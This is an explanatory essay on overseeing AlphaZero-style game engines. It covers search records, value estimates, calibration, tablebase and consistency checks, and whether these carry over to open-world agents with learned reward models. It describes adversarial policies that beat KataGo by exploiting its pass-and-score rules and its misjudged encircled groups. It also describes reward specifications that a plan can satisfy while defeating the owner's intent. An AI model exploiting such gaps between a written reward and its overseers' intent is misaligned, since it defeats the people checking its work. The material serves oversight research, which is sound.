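# How far oversight lessons from chess and Go engines apply to agents with learned values

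## How a board-game engine plans and why it looks easy to oversee

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and why, and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is hard with neural networks, because a network is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training, and nobody can simply read its reasons for an output from those numbers. The strongest chess and Go engines also contain neural networks, yet they look unusually easy to oversee because they plan move by move in a form people can follow, and the rules determine the result of every game. An AI agent working outside a game might plan in the same way, but with values it learned from people. How much of the ease would remain for such an agent depends on what produces it in the engine, so we first need to look fairly closely at how the engine works.

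The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. It played a hundred games of chess against Stockfish, a champion engine of the older, hand-tuned kind, and lost none.

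### The network and the search

AlphaZero starts from a position, which is where the pieces stand plus whatever else the rules need, including who may still castle, how often that arrangement has come up before, and how long the game has gone without progress. One neural network takes the position as input and gives two outputs.

AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. The first, called the policy network although it is only half of a network, gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves, with the illegal ones set to zero. The second, the value estimate, is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that predicts the result of the game. Paul Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, on AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, describes the pair as one function that predicts which move the program will eventually decide on and another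 that predicts who will win if the program plays both sides.

Either output could choose a move unaided, if not very well. AlphaZero uses both to steer a tree search, an exploration of possible futures in which the current position is the root and each legal move is a branch. The particular method is Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats one short pass over and over, 800 times per move during AlphaZero's training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such a pass into four phases:

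1. Select. Start at the root and keep following the most promising move, by a formula given below, until the path leaves the part of the tree that already exists.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on the new position to get its value estimate. If the game is over there (a terminal position), the rules supply the result and the engine does not need the network's estimate.
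4. Back up. Carry the score back along the path to the root, updating the record of every move on the way.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a chess study that rebuilt AlphaZero's search for comparison, states the selection rule in full. In position *s*, follow the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad \text{where} \quad U(s,a) = c \times P(s,a) \times \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

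Here *N(s,a)* is the number of passes through move *a* so far, and *N(s)* is the sum of those counts over all moves available in the position. *Q(s,a)* is the average score from the passes through *a*. *P(s,a)* is the probability the policy network gives to *a*, and *c* is a constant the programmers choose to control how much the search explores. *Q* favours moves that have turned out well, while *U* favours moves that the policy network recommends and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's *U*. Neumann and Gros (2024) note in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that *U* becomes negligible in a very large search, so the choice of move then depends on *Q*.

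### A tree worked by hand

Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the constant is 1, and an unvisited move starts with a *Q* of zero. All scores are from White's perspective.

Suppose move A wins a pawn, and the engine values the resulting position at 0.6. But Black has two good replies, which lead to positions worth 0.2 and 0.1. Move B is quieter, and the engine values the resulting position at 0.4. Black's most likely reply leads to a position worth 0.5. Five passes then go as follows.

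| Pass | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Score brought back | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (higher probability breaks the tie) | 0.6 | 1 visit, average 0.60 | no visits |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A | 0.2 | 2 visits, average 0.40 | no visits |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.57 | A | 0.1 | 3 visits, average 0.30 | no visits |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.69 | B | 0.4 | 3 visits, average 0.30 | 1 visit, average 0.40 |
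| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B | 0.5 | 3 visits, average 0.30 | 2 visits, average 0.45 |

A's average falls as the search examines Black's replies. By the fourth pass, B's exploration term alone, 0.69, is larger than A's whole score, so the search finally tries B. B's results are good enough that the search keeps exploring it.

If the search stopped here, AlphaZero would still play A in a match, because it chooses the move with the most visits rather than the highest average, and A leads by three visits to two. In training it draws its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so A would have a 60 percent chance. B has the higher selection score on the sixth pass, 0.75 to 0.64. If the position found there is worth 0.45, B also has the higher score on the seventh, 0.69 to 0.67, and then leads by four visits to three. The counts lag behind the averages, which protects the engine from choosing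 a move it has barely examined because of one high score.

For the same positions, the 2016 version of Stockfish would have given A a value of 0.1, and the early 0.6 would not have counted, because engines of that type score a move by the opponent's best reply. AlphaZero instead averages all the evaluations from its search below a move, including the 0.6.

When the search stops, it leaves a record. The *Alphazero Primer*, in the documentation for the open-source chess engine Lc0, which follows AlphaZero's design, lists the visit count and the average value among the numbers that the program stores at every node of the tree. From the tree above, a person can see that A looked good at first, that two particular replies made it look worse, and that B still looked good after further search. The record doesn't show why the network gave the position after A a 0.6.

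Real search trees are also enormous. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, so it could search nearly five million in the minute per move it had against Stockfish. Nobody reads that many, so a person checking the search would follow the most visited line and look at some of the moves the search abandoned and the places where a score suddenly fell.

### Objective, reward and value estimate

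The objective, the reward and the value estimate in such an engine are easy to confuse. The objective is what the designers want the engine to do, which here is to win at chess. The reward is the number the training procedure assigns only at the end of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value estimate is the network's prediction, made during the game, of the reward still to come.

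In chess, the reward almost matches the objective. Silver and colleagues cut off very long training games and counted them as draws, so a player who was slowly winning could receive a reward of 0. The gap is harmless there, but it shows that people design the reward and can get it slightly wrong even when the rules of the game are complete.

The value estimate is a different kind of quantity from the reward, and the two should differ even in a perfect agent. Reward belongs to a moment, whereas value adds up everything ahead:

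$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots \mid s\,]$$

where *s* is the present situation, the *r*'s are the rewards that follow it, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over the ways things might go, given how the agent will act. (Many systems also count distant rewards for less.) Imagine a chess engine whose value estimate did equal its reward. It would read zero in every position before the last. A queen sacrifice that forces mate in three would look no better than a blunder, and the search would have nothing to steer by.

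Reward and value can also have opposite signs. Suppose a trainer gave one point for capturing a pawn and subtracted nine for losing the queen. Capturing a poisoned pawn, one whose capture leads to the loss of the queen on the next move, would bring an immediate reward of +1 but have a value of −8 if nothing else followed.

What a correct value estimate has to do is fit the rewards. Its figure for a situation should equal, on average, the next reward plus its figure for the situation after that:

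$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + V(s')\,]$$

with *r* the next reward and *s′* the next situation. An overseer who finds that a value estimate differs from the reward has therefore found nothing wrong. The fault to look for is a value estimate that differs from the total of the rewards to come, and finding it requires some way to learn what those rewards turn out to be.

Even a correct evaluation can leave out a lot when it is a single number. Lc0's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search then combines them into one value, in the simplest version by subtracting the loss probability from the win probability. A value of 0.45 may therefore mean a 45 percent chance of winning with a draw otherwise, or a 72.5 percent chance of winning and a 27.5 percent chance of losing.

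### The case for easy oversight

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) comes close to arguing that engines of this kind are easy to oversee. Their agent, which played a strategy game, resembled AlphaZero but had learned its own model of how the game unfolds. They treat the search tree as an explanation that breaks a decision into steps (what an action will lead to, how good the resulting state is, which branches to drop). They argue that a person can check single steps against common sense even when the whole tree is too much to take in. They also argue that the agent would play perfectly if its learned parts were perfect, so any bad move traces back to something it learned badly.

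Some AI safety researchers have suggested that we trust a car or an aircraft largely because engineers built it from parts and can explain briefly and accurately what each part does. Training yields no such explanation. On this view AlphaZero is a hybrid, because people wrote its tree search and training produced its network. The hand-written search runs again for every move and leaves a record each time. Every machine-learning system could be called a hybrid because people write its training algorithm, but that algorithm has usually finished running before the system goes into use.

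In his essay, Christiano draws another lesson from the same family of programs, about how they are trained. The policy network learns to predict what the slow search will choose, the search then starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. Christiano sees this as a model for training capable systems safely, which is a separate matter from reading their plans.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for easy oversight. The version below is a reconstruction:

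1. A person can read the steps of the search: the moves, the positions they lead to, the counts and averages, and the arithmetic that joins them.
2. Everything opaque in the engine sits in the network's evaluation of single positions.
3. A person can check that evaluation against results, because it predicts something that the rules define.
4. So a person can oversee the engine without understanding the network from the inside, by reading the search and testing the evaluation.

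The claim that a person can read the steps is strong for AlphaZero because the program uses the exact rules of the game to work out where each move leads. Every node in its tree is a real chess position. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without those rules, using a model it learned of what follows from a move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that MuZero's tree runs through latent states, which are arrays of numbers internal to the network. A person can still read the counts and averages, but the nodes don't show board positions.

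Like the value estimate, the policy network is opaque. If it gives a strong move a probability near zero, the search may never visit that move, and the record will then contain no analysis of it. Still, the engine's play depends mostly on the value estimate. Neumann and Gros point out that an AlphaZero agent with random numbers in place of its value estimates would play almost at random, while one with a flat, uninformative policy would play only somewhat worse. An overseer with limited time should therefore spend it on the value estimates.

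The remaining premise, that the evaluation has a checkable target, plainly holds in chess. If the network scores a position at 0.45, someone can play many games from that position and compare the average result with the score.

An open-world agent is one whose actions and their effects are not contained in any closed set of rules. Suppose a household robot of this kind plans by the same kind of tree search, and its owner asks it to tidy the kitchen before guests arrive. Plan A is to sweep everything on the counter into a bin bag, and plan B is to wash the dishes and put each thing away. The robot's record might show an average of 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, along with their visit counts. If its model of the kitchen represents objects such as cups and cupboards, a person could follow every step. Some of the predictions would be easy to test, such as whether the cup ends up in the cupboard.

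It is unclear what the robot's score of 0.45 measures, because the evening has no terminal position and no rule that gives its result. Someone could write a rule, such as "the counter is clear by six o'clock", but plan A would pass even though it puts the owner's medicine in the rubbish. The owner could judge the result instead, but might be delighted at six and not miss the medicine until the following week. In practice, the robot's scores would probably depend on a learned reward model, a network trained on human judgments to stand in for a reward that nobody can write down. An overseer could then test whether the value estimate predicts that model's output, but no number of finished games would show whether the output matches what the owner wanted.

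## What a game engine's win estimate predicts and how it is checked

An engine's score is trained to predict how games would end if the engine itself played both sides from the current position. People often read it as a judgment of the position, so that 0.45 means White is somewhat better, but games between perfect players may end quite differently from the engine's own. An overseer can therefore ask separately whether the estimate matches the engine's results and whether it matches perfect play.

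### The result of a finished game as the training target

When AlphaZero has finished a training game against itself, the training program attaches the result *z* (+1, 0 or −1) to every position in the game, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was. It then adjusts the network so that the estimate *v* for each position moves closer to the attached *z*. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

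$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \pi^{T}\log p \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Only the first term concerns the value estimate. The middle term pulls the policy network's probabilities *p* towards *π*, the share of search visits each move received, and the last term discourages large weights *θ* in the network.

Suppose the engine reaches the same position in ten games, and the player to move wins six, draws three and loses one. An estimate of 1 gives an average squared error of (6 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 10, which is 0.7. An estimate of 0 also gives 0.7. An estimate of 0.5 gives 0.45, and no other number does better, because 0.5 is the average of the ten results. In general, a network that minimizes the squared error outputs an average:

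$$v(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \text{the engine plays both sides}\,]$$

After the opening, most positions appear only once in training, so the network has to estimate the average game result from similar positions.

Perfect play appears nowhere in this formula. As Garrido Merchán (2026) recounts in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that perfect play settles the result of such games in advance: one of the players has a way to win whatever the other does, or else each of them can make sure of not losing. Every chess position thus has an exact value *V\** of +1, 0 or −1, which obeys

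$$V^*(s) = \max_a\,[-V^*(s_a)]$$

where *s_a* is the position after move *a*. The minus sign is there because the opponent is then the player to move.

An estimate of 0.45 is never a chess position's exact value, because with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Chess has no dice, so the uncertainty comes from the players. The engine may overlook moves, and during training it picks some moves at random. An estimate of 0.45 can be right for a position that is a draw with perfect play if the engine often goes wrong when defending it.

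*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) illustrates how far the forecast can be from the exact value. The study ran one of Lc0's networks, without search, on tactical puzzles that each have a single clearly winning line. The policy network ranked the right move first in 23,601 puzzles. In another 8,648 it ranked a wrong move first, although an inner layer had already ranked the right one first. The side to move is winning in both groups, and on the solved puzzles the network gave that side a 63.0 percent chance of winning on average. On the failed puzzles, it gave an average of 21.6 percent and rated a loss as more likely than a win.

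The network does recognize most of these wins one move later. When the researchers played the correct move in the failed puzzles, the average estimate rose to 75.6 percent. They argue that the value output approximates results under the engine's kind of play, so a win that the policy network will probably miss adds little to it. To check this, they took the estimate after each legal move, weighted it by the probability that the policy network gave the move, and added the results. The sum was 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 percent. The policy network gave the winning move an average probability of only 16.9 percent, but that move supplied more than half of the sum.

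The sum reflects what the policy network would do alone, but the engine also uses search in the games that supply *z*. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the failed puzzles, the search spent 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. The full engine would presumably win far more than 21.6 percent of these positions, so the estimate looks too low even as a forecast of the engine's own results. The researchers think such positions most likely never occurred in training. An estimate that looks wrong may therefore be a correct forecast of imperfect play or a bad forecast, and an overseer can find out which only by testing it against results.

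### What makes the target checkable

Such a test is possible because a game's outcome function has several convenient properties, which are easy to take for granted:

- It is public. Anyone can read the rule for checkmate or for counting a Go board, including people who distrust the engine's makers.
- A computer can run it. Lc0's search does so every time it reaches a finished game.
- It covers everything that counts. An ugly win is worth as much as a beautiful one, and nothing that happens after the game can turn it into a loss.
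- It does not change. A tester can take estimates that an engine made three years ago and score them today by the same rule.
- Replaying is cheap. A tester can set up exactly the same position a thousand times, and a lost game hurts nobody.

Most forecasts outside games lack at least one of these. Judges decide a gymnastics score, so a spectator cannot recompute it from a video. Anyone can measure rainfall, but a forecaster cannot rerun a day to find out whether 70 percent was the right chance of rain. Weather forecasters instead pool many days on which they gave the same figure and check how often it rained. The same method works for engines, and it takes less computation than replaying each position many times.

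### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If an engine is calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the positions it rates at 70 percent should end in a win. Go is the simplest example because White usually receives komi, compensation for moving second that includes a half point to prevent ties. Without ties, a 70 percent chance of winning corresponds to a value estimate of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, on AlphaZero's scale.

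To run the test, take 100 positions that the engine rates at about 70 percent, let it play both sides to the end from each, and count the wins for the side it rated. The count will rarely be exactly 70. With 100 independent games, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$$

so anything from 61 to 79 wins is unremarkable, while 55 would be good evidence that the engine is overconfident. With 10,000 positions, the margin shrinks to about one percentage point either way. The positions should come from different games, because fifty positions from one recorded game all share its result and count for little more than one. The tester should repeat the exercise for positions rated at 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, since an engine can be accurate in even positions and overconfident in lopsided ones.

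Calibration alone is a weak test of an engine's estimates. If the player to move wins half of the positions in a collection, an engine that rates every one at 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the wins from the losses. A good average can also hide bad estimates. Suppose an engine rates 1,000 positions at 70 percent and wins 700 of them, but loses all 20 that contain a rare pattern it misjudges. Its estimates match the results overall, even though they were far too high for those 20. An overseer can find the error only by grouping the positions by that pattern, which requires suspecting it first.

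The accuracy of a win estimate also depends on the opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) compared the win predictions of KataGo, the strongest openly available Go engine, with the results of its games. It scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so higher scores mean worse predictions. A prediction of 70 percent scores 0.36 if the player wins and 1.20 if the player loses, and a prediction of 99 percent scores 4.6 if the player loses. KataGo's games against itself gave a baseline. In games that KataGo lost to a program trained to exploit its weakness with encircled groups, the score stayed above that baseline for most of the game, because KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 percent until shortly before the end. KataGo had been trained to predict the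 results of games against itself, and this opponent steered the game into positions that had rarely come up in those games.

### Comparisons with exact answers

Some positions can be checked without playing games, because programs have already worked out the result of perfect play. Chess endgame tablebases list the exact result for every position with up to seven pieces on the board. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Lc0 on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, including kings. They kept the won and drawn positions in which a wrong move was possible. They counted a mistake whenever Lc0's move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not when it only delayed a win. They compared a strong network, the best of its series up to May 2021, with a weak one from near the start of training. They tested each network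 with its policy alone and with a search of 400 passes per move.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, with search | Strong network alone | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
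| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Over the six endgames, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 430 without search and about one in 29,000 with search. With three pieces on the board, the strong network with search made no mistakes.

These are counts of bad moves, and Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of the value estimates to later work. But because the engine almost never errs in these endgames, its results nearly match those of perfect play, so a good value estimate should be very close to +1, 0 or −1. An overseer who found an estimate of 0.45 there could call it an error without playing any games. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by the number of moves to the checkmate that decides them, and found that the network, when it played without search, had a higher error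 rate at the distances with fewer positions.

Go has no tablebases of this kind, but it has a solver for endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate regions. The solver works out each region on its own and combines the answers, which lets it solve puzzles more than 60 moves long. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with this solver. The hardest test set was 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so giving up even one point loses the game. With 100 visits per search, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 73.6 percent of them. Husna and Müller then made an easier set of 126 positions by having the solver play perfect moves from some of these problems and recording the position at each step. KataGo found a winning move in 98.3 percent of these positions.

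KataGo also played on against the solver from the easier positions, this time with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8 percent of games. A player has to be right every time to keep a half-point win, so small error rates add up. Someone who is right 98.3 percent of the time would keep about 91 percent of wins if each game contained five or six such decisions. KataGo won every match from another set of 371 endgames, but many positions in both of the easier sets offer between four and ten winning moves, compared with one or two in the hard problems. The 90.8 percent is therefore a score on fairly easy endgames, by an engine far stronger than any human.

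Both of these studies judged moves, but Grupen and colleagues checked the value estimates themselves. They trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, and it learned to play perfectly, drawing against a perfect opponent. They compared its value estimate with the exact value in every legal position. By their figures, the squared error was above 3 in about 4 percent of positions. The largest possible error is 4, which means complete confidence in a win when the position is lost, or the reverse. The errors were worst in positions that came up rarely or never in training. In some of these, the policy network chose the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss, so the estimate was also wrong about how the engine's own play would turn out.

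The engine can play perfectly and still make bad estimates because its good moves keep it away from the positions it misjudges. A version that started its training games from random positions, and so saw every position many times, made almost no errors of this size, which suggests that lack of experience causes them. An engine's match results, however good, are therefore little evidence that its estimates are accurate in positions it avoids.

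The researchers looked for the same fault in larger games by making AlphaZero play the move it considered worst at every turn, which leads to positions it normally neglects. In 100,000 such games of each, they found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Such positions are plentiful, but the counts don't measure how common they are in normal play, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

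As of late 2026, exact checking has reached games of middling size. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured value errors in Connect Four, which has over four trillion positions, and in Hex on a seven-by-seven board, a connection game with about 10²² positions. Exact solvers for both games supplied the true values. AlphaZero's value error shrank as the researchers raised the search during training from 32 passes per move to 512. Even at 512, it stayed above the error of a much simpler method that does no tree search in training. The simpler method trains the network towards the value of the best move available, as judged by the network itself one move ahead:

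$$y(s) = \max_a\,[\,r(s,a) - V(s_a)\,]$$

Here *r(s,a)* is the reward for the move, which is zero until the game ends. This target has the same form as the equation for perfect play, whereas AlphaZero's target is the result of a whole game, including any mistakes and random moves. That may explain part of the gap. The simpler method also made a random move 30 percent of the time in training, so its training probably included more of the unusual positions used in the test, which came from random play. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. For an overseer, the result means that training can produce better value estimates than an AlphaZero engine's, even where the engine's moves are about as good as any player's. In Connect Four, AlphaZero with 512 passes per move did slightly better in matches than the simpler method, which looked only one move ahead.

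A complete check is now routine for small games. Garrido Merchán tested networks for six small games against independently written solvers at every reachable position, up to 104,399 in one game. A language model had written those networks' weights directly, so the results don't measure the accuracy of engines trained by self-play. Boige and colleagues had no practical exact solver even for Othello or nine-by-nine Go, so they used matches instead, and they didn't try chess or full-size Go. For most positions in chess and full-size Go, an overseer can compare the value estimate only with the results of further play.

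### Agreeing on who won

All of these checks depend on people agreeing on the result of a finished game. People agree in chess, but in Go two people can look at the same final board and name different winners.

A Go game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not be saved if play continued, and remove them before counting. A computer needs a scoring rule that doesn't depend on such agreement. The Tromp–Taylor rules count the board as it stands, so a player may score nothing for a region they appear to own if even one enemy stone remains in it. KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version, which first removes stray enemy stones from inside groups that could never be captured even if the player defending them passed every turn.

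Before they found the weakness with encircled groups, Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent that exploited this method of counting. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones across the large areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo, which appeared to be winning, passed. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and it won on the count because its corner held no enemy stones while KataGo's areas did. This strategy won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the opponent took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent loses to human amateurs.

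Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo's loss was real, though they grant that the opposing view seems credible at first. Some people objected that KataGo may simply have been playing by human conventions. A human in its place might well have passed, since under human scoring the scattered stones are dead and the game is won, and KataGo has optional features that make it pass and score in a more human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those features off and configured KataGo for this version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, and that its training had included these rules at least as often as any other set. The network also receives the rules in force as part of its input.

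The reply rules out the idea that someone had set KataGo to play like a human, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that KataGo had learned to. Training randomized the rules from game to game, and KataGo's author estimated that this exact version made up only a few percent of the data, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent counting versions whose differences are irrelevant here. A network trained this way could easily learn a habit of passing that is safe under most rules but loses the game under a few. That would explain the mistake, but it would still be a mistake, because the network had the information it needed to tell the cases apart. KataGo lost under the rules of the match, but how much the loss reveals about its understanding of Go is debatable. The critics have a point here, because a small rule about passing fixed the problem. Once the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while it still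 had useful moves, the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

People disagreed about which scoring method expressed what they meant by winning at Go. Anyone could apply either method to the final board and get the same count each time, but the disagreement was about the objective, so replaying games could not resolve it. In a game, one sentence naming the rules before play starts is enough to settle the question.

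The rules of a game don't settle what to reward in training, so someone has to choose. A Go game ends with a margin as well as a winner, and AlphaZero-style training normally ignores the margin. Suppose a player can either play safe and certainly win by half a point, or invade, with a 60 percent chance of winning by 20.5 points and a 40 percent chance of losing by 10.5. Playing safe is better if only the win counts, but invading is better if the reward is the margin, because it averages 0.6 × 20.5 − 0.4 × 10.5, or 8.1 points, compared with 0.5. The correct value estimate therefore depends on the reward, even when the board, the rules and the chances are the same.

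*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes the objectives that designers have given Go engines. Engines trained only to win are known to give away points in the endgame once the win is safe. KataGo maximizes a mixture of its chance of winning and a function of the expected margin. The researchers trained an engine on the margin alone, on a nine-by-nine board, for 1.4 million games. It learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early, and won only 15.5 percent of its games against one of the stronger win-only engines they tested. A strong amateur beat it 14 games to 1. Several times, in a balanced position, it passed up a narrow win to try for a larger margin, and lost the game as a result. This was a single training run, so the training setup may explain some of the weakness, but a reward based only on points encourages an engine to risk the win for a larger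 margin.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames taken from perfect play. In positions with one clearly most valuable move, it found a winning move 97.6 percent of the time but the most valuable move only 85.0 percent of the time. They suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and has not learned the small differences in value between moves. An overseer who treated every missed point as a fault would misjudge an engine whose designers mostly cared about winning. Designers can prevent this mistake by publishing their reward formula. Anyone can then compute the reward from the final board and run the calibration test with the average reward in place of the share of games won.

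## Finding contradictions in evaluations and search trees

Calibration tests and endgame tablebases both compare an engine's output with a known result. Without one, an overseer can still find errors by comparing the engine's outputs with each other. Suppose an engine rates a chess position at 0.8, but at 0.2 when the position is rotated 180 degrees. If there are no pawns and neither king can castle, the rotation makes no difference to the game, so both positions must have the same value. The overseer can tell that at least one rating is wrong without knowing who is winning.

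### Why a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such comparisons a general form. Take some inputs *x₁, x₂* and so on, such as positions or questions, and a model *f* that answers them. Let *P* be a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and let *Q* be a relation that must then hold between the true answers. (These letters have nothing to do with the *P* and *Q* of the search formula.) The model is consistent if its own answers also satisfy *Q*:

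$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

One of their examples concerns the 2026 football World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of surviving, at least one estimate is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

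The proof is short. If all the model's answers were correct, they would be the true answers, and the true answers satisfy *Q*. The model's answers don't, so at least one of them is incorrect. Where *Q* requires two answers to be equal, the size of the gap also sets a minimum for the error. If the true value is *y* and the model gives *a* and *b*, then

$$|a-b| \le |a-y| + |b-y|$$

so at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more. An engine that rates identical positions at 0.8 and 0.2 is off by at least 0.3 on one of them.

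Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. An engine that rated every position at zero would pass a check that compares its ratings of a board and a rotated copy. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss some errors.

### Four rules for a chess engine

They tested Lc0 on four rules:

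- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change who is likely to win.
- Rotated and reflected boards. Without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
- Swapped colours. If White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, each side should have the chances that the other had before.
- Recommended moves. If the engine plays its own best move, its evaluation should stay about the same.

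Lc0 used 400 search passes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. For three of the rules, the researchers took 400,000 positions from a database of chess games. The rotated and reflected boards required positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones in which both players had the same four pieces. They compared the evaluations across seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference.

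| Rule | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated and reflected boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

The 0.09 percent amounts to about 180 positions, and in each of them at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25. The rows are not strictly comparable. The figure for rotated and reflected boards is the largest of several differences, and Lc0's training probably included few such artificial positions. Engines of this family also usually turn the board to face the player to move before passing it to the network, so swapping colours barely changes the input. This may be why the colour-swap rule failed so rarely.

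Some of the failures would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Lc0 gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues treat an evaluation as a prediction of the result under best play. All four rules hold for that prediction, apart from small changes that they don't count as failures. But the evaluation is trained to predict the results of the engine's own games, and for that prediction only the forced-move rule is exact. If an engine finds a win on one board but misses it on the rotated board, the two results will differ, so different estimates could both be accurate. The violation would still reveal a fault in the engine's moves.

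More search reduces failures, but slowly. Raising the search from 400 passes to 3,200 cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The decline was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with each doubling of the search dividing the failures by roughly 1.4 to 1.9. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

Deliberately searching for failures finds more of them than random sampling. In another test of rotated and reflected boards, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest disagreements. With 1,600 passes per evaluation, the evaluations differed by more than 0.75 in 0.09 percent of the algorithm's positions, compared with 0.01 percent of random ones. One of two repeat runs found a difference above 1, which the random search never did. Stockfish, which searches by a different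 method, also produced contradictory evaluations on all four rules, though rarely.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

The same method works where there are no rules of a game, provided that people know how some true answers relate to each other. Fluri and colleagues asked the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that had not yet happened. Their questions tested four relations. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to one. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2036 cannot be slower than the forecast for 2028. And the chances of two events *A* and *B* must obey Bayes' rule,

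$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$$

because both sides are the chance that *A* and *B* both happen.

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9 percent of the tests with negated questions, 12.5 percent with reworded questions, 16.0 percent with quantities that can only rise or only fall, and 58.8 percent with Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. The Bayes' rule figure is inflated relative to the others because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation. Any difference above 0.04 counted as strong, while the probabilities for a question and its negation had to miss adding up to 1 by more than 0.2. In a separate test with reworded questions, random variation in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

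Both models are several generations old, so the rates don't describe current systems. An attempt to repair GPT-4's forecasts is of more lasting interest. The researchers instructed it to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on negated questions but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on reworded ones. Strong violations of Bayes' rule also rose, from 58.8 to 68.6 percent, though that is only five more failures in 51 tests. Training a model to satisfy some rules may thus do little for the others, so an overseer would do well to reserve some rules for testing.

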